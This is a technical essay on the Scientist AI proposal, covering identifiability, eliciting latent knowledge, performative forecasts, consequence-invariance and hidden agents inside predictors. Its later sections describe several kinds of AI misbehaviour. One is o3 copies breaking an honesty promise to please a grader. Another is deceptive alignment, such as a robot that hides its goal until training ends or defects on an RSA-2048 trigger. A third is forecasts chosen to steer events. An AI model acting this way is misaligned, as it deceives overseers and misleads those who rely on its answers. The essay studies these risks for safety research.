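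The ELBO and the reconstruction error also failed to reliably identify the good networks. Settings chosen by their score on one dataset and metric, then applied to a different dataset and metric, matched or beat a random choice in only 54.9% of trials. Someone without labels for the true factors could not have reliably told a disentangled network from an entangled one.

### Observations that restore identifiability

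Khemakhem and colleagues showed that side information can remove most of the ambiguity. Their model includes another observed variable u, such as the time of a recording or a class label, and the latents must be independent of each other given u.

In the disc example, suppose that on some days the variance of the position rises to 4, while the variance of the brightness stays at 1. After the 45-degree rotation, a and b have a correlation of −0.6 on those days. This violates the independence requirement and rules out the rotated model. The theorem requires u to take at least nk + 1 values with sufficiently different effects, where n is the number of latents and k is the number of adjustable quantities in each latent's distribution. In most such cases, the data determine the latents up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each.

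An exception remains if the latents are Gaussian and u changes only their means. Rotating several round clouds of points moves their centres but leaves them round, so the model also allows the rotated clouds.

On simulated data with five latents, the method's estimates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true values, while an ordinary VAE and two variants failed to recover the latents. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed that the theorem covers discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Scientist AI works with statements that are either true or false, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

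LeJEPA trains an encoder to predict its own next representation instead of reconstructing the data. The encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers. Training keeps the distribution of these numbers Gaussian and makes the lists for consecutive observations as similar as possible. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that this training recovers the world's latent variables up to a linear map if those variables are Gaussian and change in a suitably regular way. Within the class of worlds they study, the Gaussian is the only latent distribution with this guarantee.

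Training rules out nonlinear scrambling because it increases the average squared difference between consecutive outputs, whereas a rotation doesn't. For example, suppose each latent has a correlation of 0.9 with its value one step later. Outputting the latent itself gives an average squared difference of 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. Outputting its square, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, gives 2 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.38, because the correlation of the squares is only 0.9².

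Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, point out that no criterion based only on the distribution of Gaussian latents can detect a rotation. Their method picks the rotation with the fewest dependencies between latents and observed variables. For example, if one latent moves a cup and another moves a knife, a mixture of the two has more dependencies because it affects the pixels of both objects. The method provably recovers each latent up to order and sign, provided no two latents affect exactly the same set of observed variables and their effects don't cancel out in special ways.

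These theorems can establish that a system has one latent for the cup and another for the knife, but none of them identifies which is which, so someone still has to find out.

### Near the optimum

Most identifiability theorems also assume a perfect fit to the data. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the fit is very good but not perfect. The paper covers networks that score each possible answer by taking the dot product of a vector for the input and a vector for the answer, as many language models do for the next word. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities and use all the dimensions of their vectors, their representations are the same up to a linear map.

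This conclusion fails if the probabilities are close but not equal. One image classifier might place cats next to dogs, and another might place cats next to trucks. If both give the correct label a probability near 1, the KL divergence between their predictions is tiny, even though no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the divergence can be arbitrarily small while the representations stay far apart. They also found substantially different representations in networks trained on CIFAR-10 that performed about equally well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

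*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) links a language model's representations to the posterior over the concepts behind a text. Its derivation assumes that the model's predictions match the true next-word probabilities, so the same caution applies.

### Causes that observation can't distinguish

Two models can also differ in what causes what when every variable is visible. Suppose someone records both rain and the state of the lawn for years, and the frequencies match the report's opening example. These records fit a model in which rain wets the lawn, but they fit equally well a model in which the state of the lawn affects whether it rains. In the second model, the lawn is wet with probability 0.3, and the probability of rain is 0.75 if the lawn is wet and 0.036 if it is dry. Both models give the same probability to every combination of rain and lawn state.

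The two models differ in their predictions about interventions. If someone waters the lawn with a hose, the probability of rain is 0.25 in the first model and 0.75 in the second. An experiment with a hose would soon distinguish them, but more passive records would not. Some pairs are even harder to separate. Bengio and colleagues mention that their framework contains one model in which mass in kilograms causes mass in pounds and another in which the causation is reversed, and that nothing distinguishes them.

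### A unique posterior over indistinguishable models

It may seem to follow that a Scientist AI has no unique target either. But a VAE selects one model, while a Bayesian predictor averages over all of them with a prior that its designers fix in advance. Suppose this prior gives probability 0.9 to "rain wets the lawn" and 0.1 to "a wet lawn causes rain", and the numbers inside each model are known. Every passive record is equally probable under both, so the posterior remains 0.9 and 0.1 forever. The probability of rain after someone hoses the lawn is

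0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.3.

This is the only correct answer for that prior. With equal prior probabilities, the only correct answer would be 0.5. In both cases, the choice between the two models comes entirely from the prior.

The same holds for the rotated latents. If the prior gives every rotation of the decoder the same probability, the posterior is an even mixture of all of them, and the probability that the first latent is positive is one half for every picture. Calling that latent "position" would not make the answer more informative. A prior that favours short programs might single out one rotation, if a decoder with a separate variable for position is shorter to write. The latent would then have a definite meaning only because of the prior.

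Uniqueness therefore applies to models whose variables already have labels. It doesn't show that the variable labelled "rain" tracks rain. To conclude that, we need the prior and the data together to give little weight to models in which the variable doesn't track rain.

### Variables named by statements

Scientist AI addresses this problem by naming every variable with a statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and by using the same language for observed and latent variables.

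The training data distinguish "X is true" from "someone wrote X". Bengio and colleagues reserve the first form for direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements. Almost everything else, including a claim in a scientific paper, becomes a record that a named source said something at a certain time. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) calls this conversion a "truthification pipeline". For each recorded claim X, the system must also consider "X is true" as a latent variable that might help explain the claim. It therefore has to estimate whether X is true even in fields where the data contain few direct measurements.

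Bengio and colleagues expect the surrounding data to give these latents their intended meaning, an effect they call semantic anchoring. "It rained last night" has to fit with rain gauge readings, wet lawns, weather reports, translations of the sentence, and statements that imply or contradict it. A variable with some other meaning might match a few of these but would need extra rules for the rest, which would make the theory longer and so lower its prior probability.

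Statisticians use a similar idea, with stricter conditions. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) obtains identifiability from anchor features, which are observed variables that each depend on only one latent variable. A rain gauge reading nearly meets this condition, but a person's claim that it rained also depends on what the person saw, believed and wanted others to think.

Anchoring can shift the posterior between two theories of what "X is true" means only if the data include cases where the theories disagree. Suppose that in one theory it means that X is actually the case, and in a rival theory it means that well-informed people would conclude X. Suppose also that the rival is 10 bits shorter, so its prior probability is 1,024 times as high, and that each measurement contradicting informed opinion is nine times as probable under the factual theory. After four such measurements,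 the factual theory is ahead by about 6 to 1. With none, the rival is still ahead by 1,024 to 1. The posterior is unique in both cases.

There is also a mixed theory, in which "X is true" refers to the facts where people can measure them and to informed opinion everywhere else. No measurement can refute it. Its only disadvantage is the extra length needed to describe the boundary between the two, and nobody knows how much longer that makes it.

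### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a closely related problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and place a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains that the predicted image is then the same whether or not the diamond is still there, even if the AI's internal model of the vault includes the theft.

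One could train the AI to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" with examples that people have labelled. But the AI could fit those examples equally well by reporting what its world model implies about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the camera would say. The two answers agree whenever the labels are correct, and differ when a thief has fooled the camera. Predicting the person's answer may also be easy to learn, because a good model of the world already includes a model of people.

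Scientist AI removes the most direct route to this failure. It would record a guard's answer as "the guard said that the diamond is in the vault", so predicting what the guard says would be a separate query from whether the diamond is there. Bengio and colleagues also argue that facts explain more than opinions do. The world usually shapes what people believe, and one fact can explain what many people say in many settings.

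However, the latent "the diamond is in the vault" still gets its meaning from the records it helps explain. A variable that meant "the camera would show a diamond" would explain the images just as well. Other evidence, such as a weight sensor or an inspection of the vault, can distinguish the two meanings. If the theft leaves no trace, the records can't distinguish them, and the predictor has to rely on what it learned from other cases.

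Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully solve ELK, partly because a network might hold beliefs that it can't express as statements. In the talk, Bengio argued that it would be enough for safety if the system's confident answers could be trusted, given enough data and computing power, even if it failed to report some things it knows. This argument assumes that a statement means what the user thinks it means. When asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the latents might drift, and that he could not completely rule this out. He suggested checking their meaning against that of an ordinary language model. This check could find gross errors, but a latent that meant "what people would say" might easily pass it, because ordinary language models learn from what people say.

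### What the 2026 paper assumes

The paper labels two steps of this reply as assumptions. One is that, with enough data, the theories that dominate the posterior typically give factual latents a central role. The other is that the trained predictor has semantic coverage, meaning it doesn't confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data justify it. The paper offers semantic anchoring as an informal argument for both. Its claim that the predictor is accurate depends on semantic coverage and on the separate assumption that training converges.

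Semantic coverage would make the remaining ambiguity much less dangerous. Suppose the intended reading of a safety query gives a probability of harm of 0.4 and a mistaken reading gives 0. If the two readings have equal weight, the answer is 0.2, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would block the action. If the mistaken reading has 1,024 times the weight of the intended one, the answer is about 0.0004, and the guardrail would allow the action. Both answers could be the exact posterior under some prior, so the uniqueness requirement doesn't provide semantic coverage.

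Bengio and colleagues say that anyone who builds such a system should test these assumptions. They suggest comparing answers to "X is true" and "someone said X", rewording and translating queries, checking contradictions and implications, and trying factual queries in fields where the data consist mostly of claims. Rewording and translation would not expose a variable that stands for informed opinion, since informed people also give the same answer in French and in English. Comparing "X is true" with "someone said X" could expose it, but only on questions where the testers know that informed opinion is wrong. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) similarly separates the question of which concepts the observed attributes identify from that of when this extends to unobserved attributes.

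## How does matching a posterior differ from maximizing reward?

The posterior answer to a query depends on the prior, the data and the meaning of the query, all of which are settled before the system releases an answer. By contrast, the policy that maximizes reward generally depends on the effects of its outputs.

Suppose a bank fails with probability 5% if the system announces a 5% chance of failure, and 60% if it announces 60%. If training gives a reward of 1 whenever the bank survives, announcing 5% earns 0.95 on average and announcing 60% earns 0.4, so the best policy is to announce 5%. If the reward is 1 whenever the bank fails, the best policy is to announce 60%. The posterior answer to "How likely is failure if the system announces 60%?" is 0.6 under either reward.

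### A reward can also have a unique optimum

The difference does not lie in the form of the objective. Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward r(x) for each output x, while penalizing it for moving away from the original model π₀. The model's distribution over outputs, π, should then maximize

average of r(x) − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best distribution is

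π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule with the original model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that no other distribution does as well. The objective equals

β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*),

and the divergence is zero only when π = π*. GFlowNets have a similar equivalence with entropy-regularized reinforcement learning.

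This kind of training gives the ordinary posterior when the reward is the log-likelihood and β = 1. Suppose a model outputs "rain" with probability 0.25 and "no rain" otherwise, and the rewards are ln 0.9 and ln 0.1, the log-likelihoods of a wet lawn in each case. With β = 1, the optimum gives "rain" probability 0.75. With β = ½, it gives "rain" probability 0.96, the same result as tempering the likelihood. Without any penalty, the optimum always outputs "rain". Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Without the penalty, the optimum also isn't unique if two outputs tie for the highest reward, as with tied hypotheses at zero temperature.

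Now suppose a listener who wants to hear that the night was dry gives "no rain" a reward of 1 and "rain" a reward of 0. With β = 1, the optimum assigns "rain" a probability of 0.11. It is still unique and has the form of a posterior, but the listener's preference has replaced the wet lawn as the evidence. In the bank example, a reward for the bank's survival would lead to the 5% announcement 99.6% of the time if β = 0.1 and the original model made the two announcements equally often.

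Hubinger and colleagues describe the reward as specifying the log-likelihood. Whether the result is a true posterior therefore depends on where the reward comes from and whether the system's answers can change it. A GFlowNet scored on the prior times the likelihood of a fixed dataset qualifies, because its answers can't change the data. A chatbot scored on people's reactions does not, because those reactions aren't a likelihood and its answers influence them.

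### When a forecast moves the outcome

Strictly proper scoring rules don't solve this problem, because their guarantee holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

Suppose instead that an event happens with probability 0.2 + 0.6q after the system announces q. Only one forecast remains correct once published, because q = 0.2 + 0.6q has the single solution 0.5. But other forecasts have a lower expected loss:

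| Forecast | Actual probability | Log loss (nats) | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.200 |
| 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.665 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.665 | 0.227 |
| 1 | 0.80 | infinite | 0.200 |

Log loss is lowest for forecasts near 0.16 and 0.84. Moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.84 adds 0.058 nats of KL divergence to the loss, but makes the event more predictable, which lowers the entropy part of the loss by 0.086 nats. Brier loss is lowest at 0 and 1 and highest at the only honest forecast.

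Forecasts that influence what they predict are called performative, a term Perdomo and colleagues brought into machine learning in 2020. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are cases like the one above, where the only self-consistent forecast is not the best one. They also proved that, under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best forecast is almost never exactly self-consistent unless it lies at an extreme.

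Changing a forecast affects both its accuracy and the predictability of the event. A small change from a self-consistent forecast has almost no effect on accuracy but usually still affects predictability. For example, suppose a disaster's probability is 0.1 + 0.6q, where q is the forecast. The self-consistent forecast is 0.25, but log loss is lowest at a forecast of about 0.05. The disaster then happens 13% of the time, so the forecast understates the risk by more than half.

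If a forecast has limited influence on an event with two outcomes, designers can make the error as small as they like by choosing a suitable scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. In their simulations with a version of the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructed a class of rules that avoids this in a simple model.

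Even a system limited to self-consistent forecasts could face a bad incentive. For the bank, log loss averages 0.20 nats after an announcement of 5% and 0.67 after one of 60%, so training on real outcomes would favour the 5% forecast. But if the higher self-consistent forecast were 99% instead of 60%, its average loss would be only 0.06 nats, and training would favour announcing it even though the announcement would ruin the bank.

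Calibration checks would not distinguish the two forecasts, since the outcome occurs as often as each one predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be calibrated, in a strong sense, on the outcomes it influences and still have the highest possible loss. The forecast of 0.5 under the Brier loss is a simple example.

### Learning from outcomes without steering them

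Whether training leads to 0.5 or to 0.84 depends on how it uses the outcomes. Suppose the system announces 0.84, its developers observe that the event happens 70% of the time, and they retrain it to announce 0.70. The event then happens 62% of the time, and further rounds of retraining bring the forecast to 0.5. Each round treats the observed frequency as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of repeated retraining, and several related methods, lead to self-consistent or nearly self-consistent forecasts.

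The slope of the expected log loss shows what this procedure leaves out. With p = 0.2 + 0.6q, the slope is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q)) − 0.6 × ln(q/(1 − q)).

The first term measures the error if p stays fixed. The second comes from the forecast's effect on p. At q = 0.6, the first term is 0.17, which pushes the forecast down towards 0.5. The second is −0.24, which pushes the forecast up and outweighs the first. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes follows only the first term, while reinforcement learning that rewards a low loss on real outcomes follows both.

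Choosing between trained systems can also introduce the second term, even if nobody computes it. If developers test two saved copies of a network on live questions and keep the one with the lower log loss, they will keep a copy that outputs 0.84 over one that outputs 0.5.

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle, a design that removes the forecast's influence on the outcome being scored. A random device sometimes erases the answer before anyone reads it, and the system is scored only in those cases. Suppose the event in the example above has probability 0.3 when nobody reads a forecast. The usual theorem then applies, and 0.3 is the only best answer. If someone reads that answer, the event happens with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. The answer of 0.3 is correct for the case where nobody reads it, but readers who want to know what will happen after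 they see the answer need a different one.

### Answers as interventions

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues have the predictor estimate how likely an event is for every probability q that the system could announce. Separate code then searches for a q that equals the resulting probability. If an accurate predictor gives 0.2 + 0.6q, that value is 0.5. Such a value may not exist. For example, if people evacuate whenever the announced risk of injuries is at least 0.5, the actual risk might be 0.8 without an evacuation and 0.1 with one, so no announcement would match the actual risk. The code can then release a value that roughly minimizes the mismatch, but in this example every announcement is off by more than 0.3.

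These queries treat the announcement as an intervention. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model the same way. An announcement is normally also evidence. Someone who hears a well-informed system announce a 60% risk of failure may infer that its data included bad accounts. If a designer sets the announcement to 60% by hand, depositors may still panic, but the announcement is not evidence about the accounts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require an intervention on an answer to change the predictor's estimates of the future but not its estimates of the past.

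They also require that no training signal flow back through a released answer into the predictor. This removes the second term of the slope above. One design they suggest trains the predictor in two parts. The first part learns explanations of the existing data, and the second uses those explanations to predict the future. A stop-gradient, which blocks updates from passing a given point, keeps errors about the future from changing the explanations. The predictor then can't lower its loss by learning a view of the world that makes its later forecasts easier.

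### Relabelling the future

An objective can reward consequences in ways that are hard to spot in its code, so Bengio and colleagues also define a mathematical property, consequence-invariance. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, and nothing else depends on the result. If we swap heads and tails in every possible future, the probabilities stay the same. A system with no stake in the result should treat heads and tails alike.

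The general definition considers every one-to-one relabelling σ of possible worlds that satisfies two conditions:

- it leaves the prior probability of every event unchanged
- it leaves the past unchanged, including the dataset, everything that might have caused it, and the candidate theories of the world

The system's released answers belong to the future, along with their effects. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

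Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every query, as long as the relabelled query is also in the family.

The posterior has this property. Let D be the dataset. By the definition of conditional probability,

P_n(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D),

where P₀ is the prior. Since σ leaves D unchanged, the event in the numerator is the relabelled version of "y and x and D", and the one in the denominator is the relabelled version of "x and D". Relabelling doesn't change prior probabilities, so the ratio equals

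P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = P_n(y | x).

Many bad predictors also pass. For example, one that answers 0.9 to every query passes because it gives heads and tails the same probability. A network that has just started training will usually fail, because its errors are not symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the training objective to give Q and its relabelled version the same loss, and each training update to be as likely as its relabelled counterpart.

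They argue that an objective which rewards outcomes breaks this rule. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but releasing the first one's answers makes event A more likely and releasing the second one's makes an equally probable event B more likely. If the objective scores the first predictor higher because of A, swapping A and B should make it score the second higher. The ranking under an invariant objective can't change in this way.

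An objective can also break the rule without rewarding consequences. If training includes nine times as many questions about heads as about tails, an error about heads adds nine times as much to the loss as the same error about tails. The objective is then not invariant, although the posterior still minimizes it. Bengio and colleagues say that requiring uniform coverage of safety queries would guarantee invariance. They also concede that invariance is hard to test from a system's answers, and they leave for later work the question of exactly how it relates to the informal ban on rewarding consequences.

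### A random walk

The property can prevent the kind of steering shown in their main example. A number z starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step. Before each step, the system announces the probability of going up, and any probability it announces between ¼ and ¾ becomes the true one. Every policy within this range is perfectly self-consistent, so requiring accuracy does not limit how the system steers z. To bring z to 3, a system could announce ¾ whenever z is below 3 and ¼ whenever it is above.

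Now take the relabelling that swaps up and down, which also turns each announcement q into 1 − q. If the prior treats all possible announcements as equally likely, this leaves the prior unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor must then satisfy

Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z).

A policy must announce 0.5 at z = 0, and if it announces 0.75 at z = 1, it must announce 0.25 at z = −1. The policy that steers to 3 violates both requirements because it announces 0.75 at all three positions.

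Bengio and colleagues point out that this protection does not extend to a target that the mirror leaves in place. A predictor that outputs 0.25 when z is above zero and 0.75 when it is below satisfies the equation and keeps pulling z back to zero. In the long run, z spends about 93% of its time within two steps of zero, whereas an unguided walk would typically be about ten steps away after a hundred steps. A policy that pulls z towards 3 on the right and towards −3 on the left also satisfies the equation. If both positions are harmful, the symmetry ensures only that neither is favoured over the other.

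More symmetries give more protection. In a second example, z moves around a ring, and a random shift after deployment makes every position equally likely. An invariant predictor then can't steer towards any particular position.

How well an event is protected thus depends on how many equally probable alternatives the relabellings can exchange it for, and on whether the query language can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this caveat critical but do not analyze it. Suppose a bank has a 5% probability of failing. Relabelling the random influences on the future can turn the failure into many other events with the same probability, but a sentence could describe few of them. If no query describes any of these alternatives, the rule does not constrain the answer about the bank.

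The property also depends on the prior, because the theorem rules out only steering that the prior doesn't already contain. Bengio and colleagues note that if the prior put all its probability on one particular set of self-fulfilling announcements, the posterior would be those same announcements, which would therefore be consequence-invariant. In the random walk, this could include the policy that steers to 3.

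### What reward training produces in practice

A model can earn a high reward by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader, the program that scores its outputs, will accept. Both give the same outputs as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

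They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. For each test, they trained two versions of the same copy, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both versions then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

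| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late copy already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the main effect was the drop when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. The researchers also varied beliefs about neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader against users or leadership rose during the run, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little.

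A second model, gpt-oss-120b, became more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The average shift in its behaviour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The result may not hold for every model. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported no such effect when the method was tried on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 results show that reward training can make a model more responsive to its grader, but not how often this happens.

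Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with success. Suppose 20% of a model's responses reason about the grader and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest earn 0.5. If training reproduced responses in proportion to their reward, that share would rise to 0.12/0.52, or 23%, in one round. In the paper's toy experiment, a trait that was not part of the reward function became more common when it correlated positively with reward and less common when the correlation was negative, but a trait that no response displayed could not spread.

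*Physics of RL* uses another toy model to suggest that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task, while a habit that suits one kind may fail on another.

None of these experiments compares reward training with training towards a posterior. Training to minimize a loss on fixed data can also spread traits through correlation, since any trait that tends to accompany a lower loss can become more common. Bengio and colleagues accept this and include a term for such accidental effects in their safety bound. They do exclude a direct signal from the consequences of an answer.

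### Feedback through later training

A Scientist AI trains on a fixed dataset, so influencing what people record next year can't lower its loss in the current run. But Bengio and colleagues allow later outcomes to be added to the next system's dataset as ordinary records, so earlier answers can shape later ones.

In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues' paper, a bank has three self-consistent forecasts of a run: 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose a simple predictor is repeatedly retrained to announce the frequency of runs that followed its previous forecast. If its first forecast is 55%, runs follow slightly less than 55% of the time, and retraining lowers the forecast to 10%. If its first forecast is 65%, retraining raises it to 90%. No step rewards either result, but a small error in the first forecast determines whether a run becomes unlikely or likely.

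Bengio and colleagues' design should handle this case better, because its records would include what the system announced each time. A later predictor could use these records to learn how depositors respond, and the separate code would choose among the three forecasts.

Missing data are harder to deal with. If a guardrail wrongly classifies a medicine as harmful and blocks every trial, the data will never include evidence that the medicine was safe. The next posterior may then be wrong in the same way, so a new system could match it exactly and still repeat the mistake.

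Developers can also let the consequences of forecasts influence a predictor when they choose between designs. Bengio and colleagues forbid selecting saved copies of a predictor by their errors after deployment, and assume that nobody builds the prior or the dataset to steer events. But people will probably revise both between systems, knowing how the last system performed. If they keep whichever prior led to the best live forecasts, they could favour forecasts that make events more predictable, as in the choice between 0.5 and 0.84. Each system would still have a unique optimum, but the consequences of live forecasts would have helped determine which posterior that was.

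## Could a predictor with perfect answers contain an agent with its own goals?

If training succeeds completely, the predictor gives the exact posterior probability for every query in its family. Two different programs could produce these answers. The first, called plain here, computes the posterior and outputs it. The second, called strategic, has a goal, for example that a certain bank should fail. It also computes the posterior, but then works out which answer would serve its goal. A wrong answer would raise the loss, training would alter the program, and the altered program might no longer pursue the goal, so the strategic program outputs the correct answer too.

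The objective depends only on the answers, so it is zero for both programs, and they are the same Predictor under Bengio and colleagues' definition. At an exact minimum of a smooth loss, the slope of the expected loss is zero for every weight, so further training by gradient descent has no systematic tendency to remove the goal from one program or add one to the other.

Uniqueness rules out any steering through the answers it fixes, though it doesn't rule out that the strategic program exists. If someone secretly swapped one program for the other, nobody who saw only those answers would act differently. The same is true if the strategic program's goal is instead for the bank to survive. A correct forecast might still cause a bank run, but the plain program would have caused the same one.

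### Where the two programs could come apart

The programs can differ on any query whose answer the optimum does not determine, such as one with a contradictory condition or one outside the family. On these queries, the plain program's answer is a by-product of how it computes, while the strategic program could choose its answer for its effects without increasing its training loss.

Networks that give identical answers can also respond differently to later training. This can happen even in a network without goals, such as the one with two weights that outputs 1/(1 + e^(−w1 × w2)). It answers 0.8 with both weights at 1.177, and also with weights of 10 and 0.139. If both versions are fine-tuned towards an answer of 0.5 with a single gradient step of size 0.01, the first moves from 0.800 to 0.799 and the second from 0.800 to 0.748. Networks with identical answers can also behave differently when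 an engineer builds part of one into another system, because the new system takes over that part's internal computation, which the objective never constrained.

Third, an agent inside the predictor might influence readers through its explanations rather than its stated probabilities. Bengio and colleagues want the system to be able to return the statements it relied on as an explanation, and readers may act on those. They argue that a rationale which doesn't support its conclusion would make the stated probabilities inconsistent and so raise the loss. That would discourage false reasoning, but it wouldn't determine which of several sound explanations a reader sees.

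A program could also, in principle, affect the world through the heat its computer gives off or the time it takes to answer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter consider this unlikely, because engineers build hardware so that ordinary computations don't affect the world in these ways. A hidden agent would never have observed such an effect and would have no reason to look for one.

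Real predictors are only nearly optimal. Agarwal and colleagues' transformer had an average divergence of 0.00082 nats from the exact posterior. A predictor with that average could be exact on 999 of 1,000 queries and answer 0.05 on the other, where the posterior is 0.5. That query could be the one that matters for a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden optimizer would need a coordinated pattern of such errors to do serious harm, and their safety theorem concerns how rare such patterns are.

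### An agent that never acts differently

Arguably, the strategic program isn't an agent in any sense that matters, because its goal doesn't help explain what it does. Cohen and Hutter make a similar point about a hidden agent whose only job during training is to approve correct answers. They recall a scene from the television series *The Crown* in which the new queen complains that her job isn't hard because she never has to make a decision, and her mother replies that it is very hard to hold such power and never use it. Cohen and Hutter think the mother is wrong, because a rock could do that job just as well.

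The other answer is that agency depends on what a system would do in other circumstances. A spy who has worked as an honest clerk for twenty years is still a spy, because one message could change their behavior.

The disagreement matters less once we specify what "never" covers. If the family contains every query anyone will ever ask, nobody changes or reuses the weights, and the probabilities are the system's only effect on the world, then the program's goal makes no difference and a safety analysis can ignore it. In the terms of the 2025 argument, the strategic program would be goal-directed but have no affordances.

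Once one of these conditions fails, what the system does depends on which program it runs, and the spy is the better comparison.

### The case for worry

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known argument that training could produce something like the strategic program. Gradient descent searches for weights that do well on a training objective. The program it finds may itself search for ways to achieve an objective, which can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a program a mesa-optimizer, and call it deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training only because this protects its own objective.

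Their example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five runs, and training can change it only after the first two. If it heads for B on the first run, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B on the other three.

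Deceptive alignment needs three conditions:

- The program's objective extends beyond the next change to its weights.
- The program has some model of what training selects for.
- It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

The paper argues that a predictor with perfect answers could contain an agent with its own goals, but does not estimate how likely this is. It suggests that a program could learn about the training objective from its inputs faster than training changes its goal. Once the program's answers fully meet that objective, further training would do little to change its goal.

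Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning agents, so applying the argument to predictors takes extra steps. The robot switches to B because it can detect that training is over, but a predictor with fixed weights and no memory gives the same answer to the same query before and after training. Only something in the query could make it switch. If that query belongs to the family and the predictor answers it exactly, it doesn't switch. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues note that an agent unable to recognise deployment might defect at random. An exact predictor can't do this either, because random errors would raise its loss.

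But this conclusion depends entirely on the predictor being exact. The paper gives the factorization of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers, as one example of a signal. A program could check proposed factors with one multiplication, but training could not produce the right ones without solving the challenge, and there are roughly 10^305 primes of the relevant size, too many for random guessing to help. A query containing the factors could belong to the family and have a positive weight, and an exact predictor would answer it correctly. However, a predictor that lied only on this query would have a loss indistinguishable from zero.

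### Does planning cost too much?

A strategic program uses computation for planning that it could have used for prediction. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues accept that this counts against deception when computation is limited. They add that the overhead may be small compared with the computation a hard task requires, and that gradient descent may not lead from the strategic program to a more efficient one.

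How much planning raises the loss depends on how much computation it uses. Suppose excess loss is inversely proportional to the computation available for prediction, and planning takes 0.1% of the total. Removing the planner would then lower an excess loss of 0.001 nats by about a millionth of a nat. At the exact optimum, removing it wouldn't lower the loss at all. The computation used for planning is therefore a reason to doubt that training would arrive at a strategic program, but it gives no reason to favor one exact program over another.

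Cohen and Hutter give a stronger version of the reply. Some part of the network must compute the right answer. During training, the hidden agent only approves that part's output, and a constant "yes" would work as well. Training should therefore put the agent's weights to better use, or at least degrade them. Similarly, they argue, if a network learns to identify both pictures and music and then trains only on pictures, its ability with music will fade.

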